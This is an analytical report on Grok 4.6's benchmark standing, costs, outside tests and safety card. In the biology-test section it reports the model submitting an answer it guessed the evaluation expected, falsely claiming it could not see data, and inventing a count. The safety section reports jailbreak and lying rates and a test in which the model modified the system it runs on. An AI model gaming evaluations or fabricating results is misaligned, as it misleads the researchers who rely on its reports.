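The calculation overstates the error because it assumes that repeated attempts at a task always end the same way, so five attempts at a banking conversation provide no more information than one. At the other extreme, if every attempt were independent, Terminal-Bench's share of the error would be 0.31 points instead of 0.54.

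The SciCode line, by contrast, probably understates the error. Its 288 steps belong to 65 larger problems (SciCode's other 15 are set aside for development), and a model that misunderstands a problem may fail several of its steps. Miller recommends counting each such group as one unit. Using 65 units instead of 288 raises the error of the whole index to about 1.1.

The estimate for GDPval-AA assumes a rating comes from one comparison on each of the 220 tasks against an equally strong opponent. The true figure depends on how many comparisons the judges made, but doubling the estimate would raise the total only to about 1.1.

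Formulas of this kind do not account for errors that would remain even with more tasks, such as a wrong answer key or a judge biased toward tidy slides.

#### Why comparisons are more precise

All the models took the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would have lowered all their scores. This makes the error in the gap between two models smaller than it would be if each had taken its own set. In that case, an error of 1.0 in each total would give an error of 1.4 in the gap, and even Opus 5's two-point lead would mean little.

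Suppose two models take a test of 100 tasks, and model A passes 80 while model B passes 76. Both pass 71 of the tasks and both fail 15, so only the other 14 help show which model is better. A passes nine of those and B passes five. Comparing the models task by task gives the four-point gap a standard error of 3.7 points, while treating the two scores as unrelated gives 5.9.

How much this helps depends on how often the models succeed and fail on the same tasks. Miller measured correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks, where 1 would mean that they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. If that range holds for the August index, the standard error of the gap between two models' totals is between 0.8 and 1.2 points. Calculating a precise figure would require each model's result on every task.

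If Artificial Analysis ran the same tasks again, the models' order could change only because of luck in each attempt. By the same arithmetic, that luck contributes at most about 0.6 points to each total.

### Other weights

Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 have enough published results to check whether their order depends on how the tests are weighted. Grok 4.6 averaged 67.5 on the three agentic tests, and Kimi K3 averaged about 62.8. On the tests without tools, Kimi K3 averaged 56.7 and Grok 4.6 averaged 54.6. The index gave agentic tests half the weight, and Grok 4.6 stays ahead as long as they get more than about 31%. With the lower banking result from December, that threshold would rise to about 44%.

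The order of Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 differs between two simple alternative weightings. If the index gave its four categories a quarter each, as it did in January, Grok 4.6 would score 61.4 and Kimi K3 60.6. If all nine tests counted equally, Kimi K3 would lead by a tenth of a point.

Missing results rule out a full recalculation for the Claude models and Sol, but the known results show which weights matter. Moving five percentage points of weight from banking to Humanity's Last Exam would widen Fable 5's lead over Grok 4.6 by about one point, and the opposite change would erase it. Opus 5's two-point lead is less sensitive to the weights. Moving all of Humanity's Last Exam's 12% weight to Terminal-Bench, where it and Grok 4.6 were level, would reduce that lead by only about one point.

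The tie with Sol is the most fragile, because it rests largely on the 4% weight that Artificial Analysis gave to the non-hallucination rate. If that weight went to accuracy instead, Sol would gain about 2.3 points on Grok 4.6, assuming Sol's results were close to GPT-5.5's. The tie therefore doesn't show that the two models are equal in knowledge or problem-solving, though rewarding a model for admitting ignorance is a good idea, and most users would probably want it to count for something.

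Artificial Analysis later changed the index's tests and weights. Its *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Sol at 47 and Grok 4.6 at 44 on version 4.3.

### Which claims hold

"In line with GPT-5.6 Sol" is a fair description of Grok 4.6's August result. The two models' totals were equal, and the judges' preference for Grok 4.6's office work was too slight to distinguish from chance. The data would also fit a real difference of a point in either direction. The description does not extend to other mixes of tests, and Sol later led by three points on a different mix.

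Grok 4.6 was very probably behind Opus 5. The two-point gap between them is 1.6 to 2.5 times its standard error, so there is a chance of a few percent that a fresh set of tasks would reverse the order. Rounding weakens the case a little, since the unrounded gap could be close to one point. But Opus 5 was also ahead on the test with the most weight, and its lead grew to seven points when Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

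The evidence that Grok 4.6 was behind Fable 5 is much weaker. The gap was one point, about the size of its standard error, and either the June rating or the decision to use a fallback could have produced it.

Grok 4.6 ranks just ahead of Kimi K3 in the published index, but this is weak evidence that it is the better model. Its lead is between 0.3 and 1.3 points, depending on the banking result, and disappears if all the tests count equally. Grok 4.6 has a solid lead in office work, but a buyer who mainly needed scientific code or answers from long documents would have had better results from Kimi K3.

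## What Grok 4.6 cost to run

Price may decide which model a buyer picks when several score within a few points. SpaceXAI charged the same for Grok 4.6 as for Grok 4.5, $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5 cost $5 and $25, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. Grok 4.6's output tokens were 76% cheaper than Opus 5's and 80% cheaper than Sol's.

These prices are per token, so a model with lower prices can still cost more to run if it uses more tokens. Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.6's cost per task at $0.84. Kimi K3, with list prices of $3 and $15, cost the same, while Grok 4.5 had cost $0.31 in July.

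### From tokens to dollars

A model has no memory between requests, so in an agentic task the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, including documents and the results of earlier commands. Providers cache this text to avoid processing it repeatedly, and they charge less for cached input. SpaceXAI charged $0.50 per million tokens for cached input to Grok 4.6, a quarter of the normal input price.

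Suppose Grok 4.6 starts with 40,000 tokens of documents. At each turn it writes 2,000 tokens, including a command, and the command returns 3,000 tokens of results. Those 5,000 tokens become new input at the next turn:

| Turn | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 9.20 cents |
| 2 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 4.20 cents |
| 3 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 2,000 | 4.45 cents |
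| **Total** | **50,000** | **85,000** | **6,000** | **17.85 cents** |

Without the cache, the three turns would cost 30.6 cents. If the task continued in the same way for 30 turns, it would cost $2.33. Cached input would account for $1.60 of that, despite having the lowest price per token, because there would be so much of it.

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task by averaging the cost of a task in each test, then weighting these averages as it does in the index. On the September version of the index, one pass through all the tests cost $2,352 with Grok 4.6 at high effort. The unweighted average was about 24 cents for each of roughly 9,700 tasks, but the weighted figure was $1.86 because thousands of those tasks were short knowledge questions with little weight.

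The firm takes token counts from the test run but uses live measurements of how often each model's input comes from the cache. A model's cost per task can therefore change after the test even if its prices stay the same.

### Compared with other leading models

The known costs from before and after Artificial Analysis changed its cost method on 30 July are:

| Model | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
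| Grok 4.5 (high) | $0.31 | – |
| Grok 4.6 (high) | – | $0.84 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 | $0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | $1.04 | $0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | about $2.04 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (max, with fallback) | $2.75 | – |

The Opus 5 figure is an estimate. Artificial Analysis reported on 24 July that Opus 5 cost 26% less per task than Fable 5, which had cost $2.75 a week earlier. Unless the new method changed the Claude figures a lot, Grok 4.6 cost less than half as much per task as Opus 5.

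Grok 4.6's cost advantage over Sol was much smaller. The $0.95 figure comes from the blogger Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, which compares settings using Artificial Analysis data. The article is undated, but its scores match the August version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* also confirms Dubach's figure of $0.18 for Sol at low effort.

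OpenAI cut Sol's prices to $4 and $20 sometime between 12 August and the September comparisons. If the $0.95 per task already reflects the cut, Sol would have cost between about $1.19 and $1.43 on the day Grok 4.6 came out, depending on how much of the bill was for output. Grok 4.6 was therefore between 12% and 41% cheaper than Sol per task, a much smaller gap than the 80% difference in their output prices.

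Input made up most of the cost of running Grok 4.6 and Sol at max on the index in September, although Artificial Analysis called the output price "the dimension that dominates cost in reasoning-heavy workloads". Grok 4.6 used 36,000 output tokens per task, which cost 22 cents out of $1.86. Sol at max used 29,000, which cost 58 cents out of $1.99. By then, Sol's cached input was slightly cheaper than Grok 4.6's, at $0.40 per million tokens.

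### Why the cost rose from $0.31 to $0.84

Artificial Analysis described SpaceXAI's flat pricing as "unusual at the frontier", where better models have typically cost more. But the price of cached input rose from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens, and the cost per task nearly tripled. The firm's blended price, which assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token, rose 12%, from $1.21 to $1.35 per million tokens.

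Some of the increase in cost per task may come from the change of method. The notice of 30 July mentioned "slight absolute increases in cost estimates" without explaining them. A comparison on the September version avoids this problem, because both models' costs come from the same method. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists Grok 4.5 at $1.04 per task, so Grok 4.6 cost 79% more at the same effort label. (Both figures are higher than in the summer because the new tests include longer tasks.)

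If Grok 4.6 was also 79% more expensive than Grok 4.5 in August, Grok 4.5 would have cost about $0.47 by the August method. The new model would then account for 37 cents of the 53-cent rise, and changes in measurement for the other 16. The measurement changes probably account for less than that, because 16 cents would have raised Grok 4.5's cost by half, which is not "slight", and the figures for Kimi K3 and Sol fell over the same period.

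The September figures also help to show how much of the extra cost came from the higher cache price and how much from using more tokens. Grok 4.6 cost 82 cents more per task than Grok 4.5. It wrote 9,000 more output tokens per task, but these added only 5 cents, and the other 77 cents came from input. The higher cache price added 66 of those 77 cents if cached tokens made up all of Grok 4.6's input bill, or 33 cents if they made up half, and reading more tokens added the rest.

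Applying these proportions to August gives a rough split of the 53 cents:

| Cause | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Higher price for cached input | 15 to 30 cents |
| More input and output tokens | 7 to 22 cents |
| Revised method and other changes in measurement | about 16 cents, probably less |

If the method contributed less than 16 cents, the other two causes contributed more. The split also depends on what SpaceXAI charged for cached input in July. The August announcement and the September page give $0.30 for Grok 4.5, but Artificial Analysis listed $0.50 when the model launched. The $0.50 figure may have been a mistake, or SpaceXAI may have lowered the price afterwards. If the July calculation used $0.50, the increase from $0.31 came entirely from more tokens and the new method.

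### Prompts above 200,000 tokens

When Grok 4.5 came out, Artificial Analysis reported that its costs doubled for inputs longer than 200,000 tokens. SpaceXAI's announcement of Grok 4.6 doesn't mention this rule, only that pricing "starts at" $2 and $6 and that a fast variant costs twice as much. "Starts at" could refer to the fast variant, a surcharge on long prompts, or both.

The question matters for heavy users because Grok 4.6 accepts up to 500,000 tokens at once. Sending it 250,000 tokens of new documents would cost 50 cents at the listed price, or $1 if the old rule still applies.

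### Half the turns, a quarter of the tokens

Artificial Analysis also measured token use on AA-Briefcase, its private test of office tasks from simulated projects lasting several weeks. It reported that Grok 4.6 averaged about 53 turns and 0.5 billion input tokens per task, while Opus 5 at max averaged 103 turns and 2.0 billion.

The token figures can't be averages per task, because half a billion tokens over 53 turns would be more than nine million per turn, many times what Grok 4.6 can accept. The cost of Opus 5 also rules this out. It was $17.79 per task on this test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), but two billion tokens would cost $100 even at a hundredth of the model's normal input price.

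The billions are almost certainly totals for all 91 tasks in the test. Dividing by 91 gives plausible numbers:

| | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 53 | 103 |
| Input tokens per task | 5.5 million | 22 million |
| Input tokens per turn | 104,000 | 213,000 |

The ratio between the models is the same either way, so Grok 4.6 still used a quarter as many input tokens, mostly because it needed about half as many turns. The harness resends the conversation on every turn, so a task with twice as many turns has twice as many requests, and the average request is about twice as long. Total input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, and (53/103)² is 0.26.

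If nine tenths of Grok 4.6's input came from the cache, the input would have cost about $3.60 per task at the listed prices, plus a smaller amount for output. Opus 5 at max effort would still have cost several times as much. Running Opus 5 at lower effort narrows the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it cost $10.41 per task at high effort.

The difference is similar on coding tasks. The technology vendor Ampere.sh lists results for CursorBench 3.2, which uses tasks based on real sessions in Cursor. Grok 4.6 at high effort cost $2.34 and took 39 steps per task, while Opus 5 at max effort cost $8.23 and took 78 steps. The two models scored almost the same. Cursor helped train Grok, so this is weaker evidence than a result on an unrelated company's test.

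### Speed

Grok 4.6 took about 10 minutes per task, compared with seven and a half for Sol and a little over eight for Grok 4.5. It took longer than Sol because it wrote more and produced fewer tokens per second. In September, it produced 59 per second at high effort, while Sol produced 65 at max.

Artificial Analysis calculated these times by dividing output tokens by output speed. The calculation leaves out the wait before the first token and the time the model's commands take to run. Grok 4.6 began answering after 41 seconds, and Sol after 99.

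### The Pareto frontier

Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4.6 on the Pareto frontier of score and cost, which consists of the models for which no other model is both better and cheaper. A model also drops off if another equals it on one measure and beats it on the other. These are some of the options on the August version of the index, using Dubach's costs for Sol:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
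|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 51 | $0.18 |
| Grok 4.6, low | 52 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 56 | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 57 | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 59 | $0.63 |
| Kimi K3 | about 60 | $0.84 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 61 | $0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 61 | $0.95 |

Kimi K3 is not on the frontier because Grok 4.6 scored slightly higher at the same cost. If Kimi K3 had cost one cent less, both could have been on it. Opus 5 stays on the frontier whatever it costs, because no other model scored higher.

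A model on the frontier is therefore not necessarily good value. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 50 for about $0.028 per task, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Grok 4.6 scored 11 points more and cost 30 times as much. The extra cost may be worth paying for a task that only Grok 4.6 can do, but not for one that both models can. The choice between Grok 4.6 at high and Sol at xhigh is closer, because the higher-scoring option gains two points for an extra 21 cents per task.

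Grok 4.6's place also depended on its competitors' prices. If Dubach's figures date from before OpenAI's price cut, the cut would have lowered the cost of Sol at max to between $0.63 and $0.76, less than Grok 4.6 for the same rounded score. On the September version of the index, Sol needed only xhigh effort to match Grok 4.6's rounded score, and it cost $1.18 per task while Grok 4.6 cost $1.86.

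## What other tests and observers found

Grok 4.6 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on one mix of tests. On others, it ranked anywhere from first to well behind Sol. It generally did better on office work than on long programming tasks.

### SpaceXAI's table

SpaceXAI published ten results with the model on 12 August. It compared Grok 4.6 with Sol and Claude Fable 5 but not with Claude Opus 5, the leader of the Intelligence Index. The last column fills that gap. The index score in it comes from Artificial Analysis, and the other figures come from SpaceXAI's longer model card:

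| Test | What the model does | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Nine tests combined | 61 | 56 | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | Office work in 44 occupations | 1753 | 1526 | 1728 | 1741 | 1849 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | Office projects lasting weeks | 1577 | 1313 | 1502 | 1574 | 1715 |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and legal tasks across several programs | 57.5% | 47.1% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 60.6% |
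| Harvey LAB | Legal work on client files | 15.8% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | Software changes in Cursor | 69.9% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 70.5% | – |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Code changes that a project's maintainers would accept | 61.3% | 56.6% | 60.6% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 65.9% | 54% | 73% | 70% | 74% |
| APEX-SWE | Connecting systems and diagnosing faults | 56.4% | 53.6% | – | 58.8% | 63.7% |
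| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Hard command-line tasks | 26% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 34.1% | 43.5% |

Grok 4.6 came first on GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase and Harvey LAB among the models in SpaceXAI's table, which omits Opus 5. With Opus 5 included, Grok 4.6 leads only on Harvey LAB. SpaceXAI gave no reason for the omission. The model card, dated the same day as the announcement, includes Opus 5 in most of its charts, even though Opus 5 was less than three weeks old.

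The announcement also seems to contain a copying error. It lists Fable 5 at 63.6% on FrontierCode, but in the model card that is Opus 5's score, and Fable 5 has 64.9%. The announcement also leaves Sol's APEX-SWE score blank. This omission did not help SpaceXAI, since the card lists Sol at 45.8% at xhigh effort, far behind Grok.

Outside companies ran most of these tests. Mercor ran the two APEX tests, Cognition ran FrontierCode and Datacurve ran DeepSWE. The exception is CursorBench, which Cursor ran itself. The results are more independent than those in most companies' launch tables, although SpaceXAI still chose which ones to publish.

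SpaceXAI published Grok 4.6's result on SWE-Marathon, a test of programming jobs that can take hours and millions of tokens, in the model card but not in the announcement. SpaceXAI promoted the model for "long-running agents", but it did poorly on this test, solving 31.9% of the tasks, compared with 42.5% for Sol, 48.1% for Kimi K3 and 50% for Opus 5.

#### An easy test and a hard one

Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version in the August index, level with the leading models. Their scores differed more on version 3.0, which has harder tasks. If Artificial Analysis had used version 3.0 at the same 16% weight, Sol would have led Grok 4.6 by about 1.4 index points instead of tying with it, assuming the two were level on version 2.1. Opus 5's lead would have grown from two points to almost five.

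Some of the gap may come from the harness, because Grok 4.6 used Grok Build on version 3.0 and Terminus 2 on version 2.1. But Grok 4.6 also scored seven points below Sol on DeepSWE, where it ran in a harness that SpaceXAI did not make.

#### Office projects

In AA-Briefcase, the model works through the files of a simulated project, without internet access, and produces spreadsheets, memos and presentations. The rating combines how many of the experts' requirements the work meets with pairwise judgements of its analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis found Grok 4.6 consistently strong on requirements, analysis and presentation, and called it "Fable 5-tier". The three-point difference between Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 was negligible, and Opus 5 was far ahead of both.

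This is some of the best evidence that Grok 4.6 really improved at office work. The tasks are private, so SpaceXAI could not have trained on them, and Grok 4.6 still gained 264 points over Grok 4.5. It gained 227 points on GDPval-AA, whose tasks are public.

#### Legal work

Both models failed most of the tasks on Harvey LAB, where Grok 4.6 completed 15.8% and Sol 2.5%. The scoring exaggerates the gap between them, because a model gets credit for a task only if its work meets every requirement. Suppose that each task had 20 requirements and that success on one did not affect the others. A model that met 91% of the requirements would complete about 15% of the tasks (0.91²⁰), and one that met 83% would complete about 2%. A lawyer correcting the drafts would notice a difference, but not a sixfold one.

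### Biology tasks

The day after the release, the biology software company LatchBio ran Grok 4.6 on short data-analysis tasks. LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* is based on 1,716 runs and places the model roughly level with Opus 5 and Sol at a much lower cost. This result agrees fairly well with the Intelligence Index, which does not include these tasks.

LatchBio also read the records of the runs and found that Grok 4.6 wrote five to eight times as much reasoning as Grok 4.5. On one set of tasks, both models took a median of 14 turns, so Grok 4.6 was reasoning more between actions.

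The extra reasoning often helped. In one task, the data came from thousands of points measured in tissue from only eight donors. Grok 4.5 treated the points as independent, which makes chance differences look significant, and wrongly reported that all ten genes differed. Grok 4.6 grouped the data by donor and correctly found that none did. It was right in all three of its attempts, while Grok 4.5 was never right.

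In other tasks, Grok 4.6 abandoned a good answer after further reasoning. In one run, it calculated a threshold of 800, declared the task finished, then reopened it and eventually submitted 100 because it had decided that "the evaluation setup expects 100". Grok 4.5 calculated one value and reported it. On SpatialBench, one of LatchBio's tests, Grok 4.6 did worse overall than Grok 4.5.

Two faults that barely appeared in Grok 4.5 are more worrying. In over 10% of runs, Grok 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it could not see the data, sometimes after listing those files. Once it made up a count of 46 living organoids (tiny lab-grown tissues) although the image it needed was in the folder. It also broke 226 words or commands with stray spaces, up from 21.

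An invented number counts the same as any other wrong answer in a benchmark score, but it is worse for a researcher than an error message because it doesn't look wrong.

### Votes and missing results

Arena, a public website, shows people two anonymous answers to their own request and asks which is better. ApX, a site that collects model rankings, lists Grok 4.6 on Arena as 4th for building websites, with a rating of 1629, and 42nd for general text, with 1461. The list is undated, and later models may have pushed Grok down. The gap between the two ranks is consistent with SpaceXAI training the model mainly for agentic work and not initially offering it in its consumer chatbot.

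Neither ARC Prize nor the research organisation METR is known to have published a result for Grok 4.6, and SpaceXAI's card includes no results from their tests. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test measures how efficiently the model acts as well as whether it finishes. Either test would have been a useful check, since both differ greatly from those in the index.

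### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs mostly on philanthropic grants, also combines many benchmarks into one number. The method differs from the Intelligence Index because nobody sets the weights by hand. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how the model's capability *C* compares with the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

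The slope *s* controls how quickly scores rise with capability. For a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 73% with a slope of 0.1 and 95% with a slope of 0.3. A program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the models' known scores together. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch can place a model that hasn't taken every test, because results on a few benchmarks of known difficulty are enough. It requires at least four. The fit accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, so adding an easier one doesn't raise every model's score as it would in a plain average.

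No Epoch score for Grok 4.6 is known, so Epoch's index can't be used to check the tie with Sol. Its scores for earlier models do support the Intelligence Index's results for the year before. Epoch AI rates Grok 4 at 147.1, the same as o3 and slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were Grok 4's two closest rivals in July 2025. Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, has 148.9, a gain of less than two points in nine months. Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, about 12 points more. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap amounts to about ten months.

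An Epoch score for Grok 4.6 might well be lower than the Intelligence Index suggests. Epoch's method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out Elo ratings such as those of GDPval-AA, which supplied almost half of Grok 4.6's gain. Epoch's scores also can't settle a difference of a point or two between leading models, since the confidence interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 158.2 to 169.2.

### People who tried it

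Early users mostly agreed that Grok 4.6 was more capable than Grok 4.5, but disagreed about its speed. In *Grok 4.6 – A field guide*, Eric Zakariasson (2026), who had used the model for weeks before its release, praised its informative progress reports and "how fast it is". In *Grok 4.6 is here*, the blogger DeepakNess, who had liked Grok 4.5 for its speed, found the new model a bit slower but still fast enough. The measured times per task support DeepakNess's account.

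The developer and YouTuber Theo Browne gave the most detailed critical review. *Grok 4.6 catches up on benchmarks but loses its edge*, a written summary of his video, reports that Browne thought the model smarter but less useful than Grok 4.5, because it was slower and cost more per task. Its web pages looked dated. When Browne asked it to rebuild a small fish game in 3D, the result opened to a black screen. After feedback and a screenshot, Grok 4.6 produced a version with left and right reversed. Kimi K3 did much better.

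Grok 4.6 did well on Browne's real projects. It carried out a security audit without errors, planned a switch from one programming interface to another, and then wrote a change of about 1,000 lines. Browne complained about its design work, but Arena voters ranked it 4th for websites. Their many votes are stronger evidence than one reviewer's handful of prompts, although a game that doesn't start is a failure regardless of the reviewer's taste.

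Browne also distrusted the CursorBench result because data from that test had earlier leaked into training. Leaving the result out would change little, since Grok 4.6 beat Sol on that test by less than three percentage points.

### Safety testing

None of the nine tests in the August index measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, resists manipulation or stays under its operators' control. The closest to a measure of safe behaviour is the non-hallucination rate, which has a 4% weight. Safeguards can lower the score, as Anthropic's filters and fallback probably did for Fable 5. SpaceXAI wrote that it never silently switches to another model.

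SpaceXAI's announcement had three short paragraphs on safety and described its "widest-ever suite of pre-deployment testing". The numbers are in the model card. Lower is better for all of these:

| Test | What it counts | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | Harmful help after attempts to trick the model | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful help on a public set of attacks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
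| General refusals | Harmful help in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| HackerBench | Help with harmful or ambiguous hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Self-harm | Poor responses to people in crisis | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| MASK-Rectified | Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in two internal test suites, up from about 97%. But it did worse than Grok 4.5 on StrongREJECT, self-harm and lying, and SpaceXAI did not explain why. The rates are all low, but for a model with many users, even 0.84% of conversations about self-harm could involve a lot of people.

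Sol helped with 35.7% of the risky requests on HackerBench, about five times Grok 4.6's rate. SpaceXAI wrote that test and uses it to check its own safeguards, which gives Grok an advantage. Five days after the launch, the company corrected its results on HackerBench, self-harm and MASK without listing the old figures.

SpaceXAI also tested what the model could do with its safeguards off. Grok 4.6 reproduced 79.7% of the known software vulnerabilities on CyberGym, against 83.6% for Sol, and scored 67.4% on a test of virology laboratory problems, up from 65.5%. The company concluded that the model's dual-use biological knowledge stayed below the thresholds in its safety framework, but did not list the thresholds with the results. It also said that outside evaluators, whom it did not name, had confirmed the cybersecurity findings.

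#### What the card leaves out

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) names two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, was organised around both and also covered harmful manipulation. The Grok 4.6 card has no section on loss of control or manipulation. SpaceXAI describes its main purpose as detailing the model's capabilities.

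The card presents an experiment relevant to AI control as a selling point. SpaceXAI had an early version of Grok 4.6 try to speed up its own operation. In five hours it tested 297 ideas and proposed seven code changes, three of which SpaceXAI adopted. The gains were small, at 1.5% for writing text and 3.1% for reading it. Still, a safety report would normally cover the risks of a model changing the system it runs on.

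#### Outside reaction

Because of the company's history, outside comment dealt mostly with whether SpaceXAI had published safety documents at all. No detailed outside review of the Grok 4.6 card is known. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described how the company had skipped the industry practice of publishing such documents in July 2025. A year later, Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reported the argument of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that SpaceXAI may have broken California's transparency law around the release of Grok 4.5.

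Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) complained on 13 August that Grok 4.6, too, had come without a model card. The card is dated 12 August, so the complaint was wrong unless SpaceXAI posted the card late. Even with the card, Forkast's wider concern that developers knew little about how the model behaves on long unsupervised tasks is still reasonable.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticized xAI for setting a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK, a test for lying, and then releasing a coding model that scored 71.9%. Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%, but the two scores are not comparable because SpaceXAI now uses a revised grading that excludes answers where the model is obviously playing a role.

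### The press, and Musk's claim to first place

Most press coverage was favourable and relied on the Intelligence Index. 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* described the company as "repairing Grok's reputation". Liu quoted users who were pleased to get a better model at the same price. Axios also quoted a sceptic, John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, who said, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." Axios noted that those two laboratories had stronger unreleased models, which no public ranking can include.

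Musk made stronger claims for the model than the press did. According to Liu, within two hours of the launch he had shared about ten posts praising it and called it "objectively" number one when intelligence, speed and cost are all considered.

The claim is strongest on cost. On the day of release, Grok 4.6 was probably the cheapest way to score 61 or more, at $0.84 per task. Artificial Analysis also placed it on the Pareto frontier of cost and performance for every agentic test in the index, though several models share such a frontier and being on it does not mean ranking first.

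Grok 4.6's speed counts against the claim. On the September version of the index, Sol at max finished each task two and a half minutes sooner than Grok 4.6 and cost 13 cents more, or about $3 per hour of waiting saved. At OpenAI's higher August prices, each hour saved would have cost roughly $18, assuming cached input was more expensive in the same proportion as other input. A professional waiting for the result might pay that, but a company running thousands of tasks overnight would not. SpaceXAI's fast variant costs twice as much as the standard one, which would make it more expensive than Sol.

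Combining the three qualities into a single ranking requires deciding how many index points a minute or a dollar is worth, and buyers will disagree about that. Musk gave no formula. A buyer who needed a score of at least 61, wanted the lowest bill and didn't mind waiting had good reason to put Grok 4.6 first. A buyer who wanted the best work regardless of price would have chosen Opus 5, and for simple tasks many far cheaper models would be good enough.

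## September to December 2026: a revised index and a score of 31

Grok 4.6's score stayed at 61 for just over three weeks. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis started replacing the tests in the index, and by December the same model scored 31.

The firm issued versions 4.2, 4.3, 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 in September, version 5.0 on 27 October, and two patches after that. Artificial Analysis gives the weights in its version history:

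| Test | 4.1.1 (August) | 4.2 (4 September) | 4.3 (September) | 5.0 (27 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 20% | 10% | 10% | – |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 14% | 5% | – | – |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% (2.1) | 10% (2.1) | 10% (4.0) | 10% (4.0) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | – | 15% |
| SciCode | 8% | 10% | 10% | – |
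| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15% |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10% (v2, hard subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10% (HLE-Diamond) |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | – | – |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% | 5% | – |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had dropped five of the nine August tests from the index. It kept the other four, but moved to new versions of Terminal-Bench, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam and halved the number of questions in AA-Omniscience.

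### Two revisions in September

Artificial Analysis had been preparing version 5 for months and brought parts of it forward because new models were arriving so quickly. It wanted the tasks to be harder and more realistic, and more of them to be private. It also wrote that it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" during the recent big launches. Grok 4.6 came out during that pause, so its score of 61 comes from the last weeks of a set of tests that the firm already planned to replace.

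Version 4.2 moved about a third of the index's weight to different tests. Much of it came from tests on which Grok 4.6 had done very well, such as GPQA Diamond (93.5%) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (88.4%). Most of it went to AA-Briefcase, where the model's August rating of 1577 converts to 54%, and to GDP.pdf, where it scored 17.2%. Weighted by the amounts moved, Grok 4.6 averaged about 69% on the tests that lost weight and about 39% on those that gained it. The reweighting alone would have lowered its score by a third of that 30-point difference, or about ten points, to 50 or 51.

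A score of 17.2% on GDP.pdf is less poor than it looks, because an answer earns nothing if it misses a single criterion. The test's 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, about 13 each. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored highest, at 33.2%.

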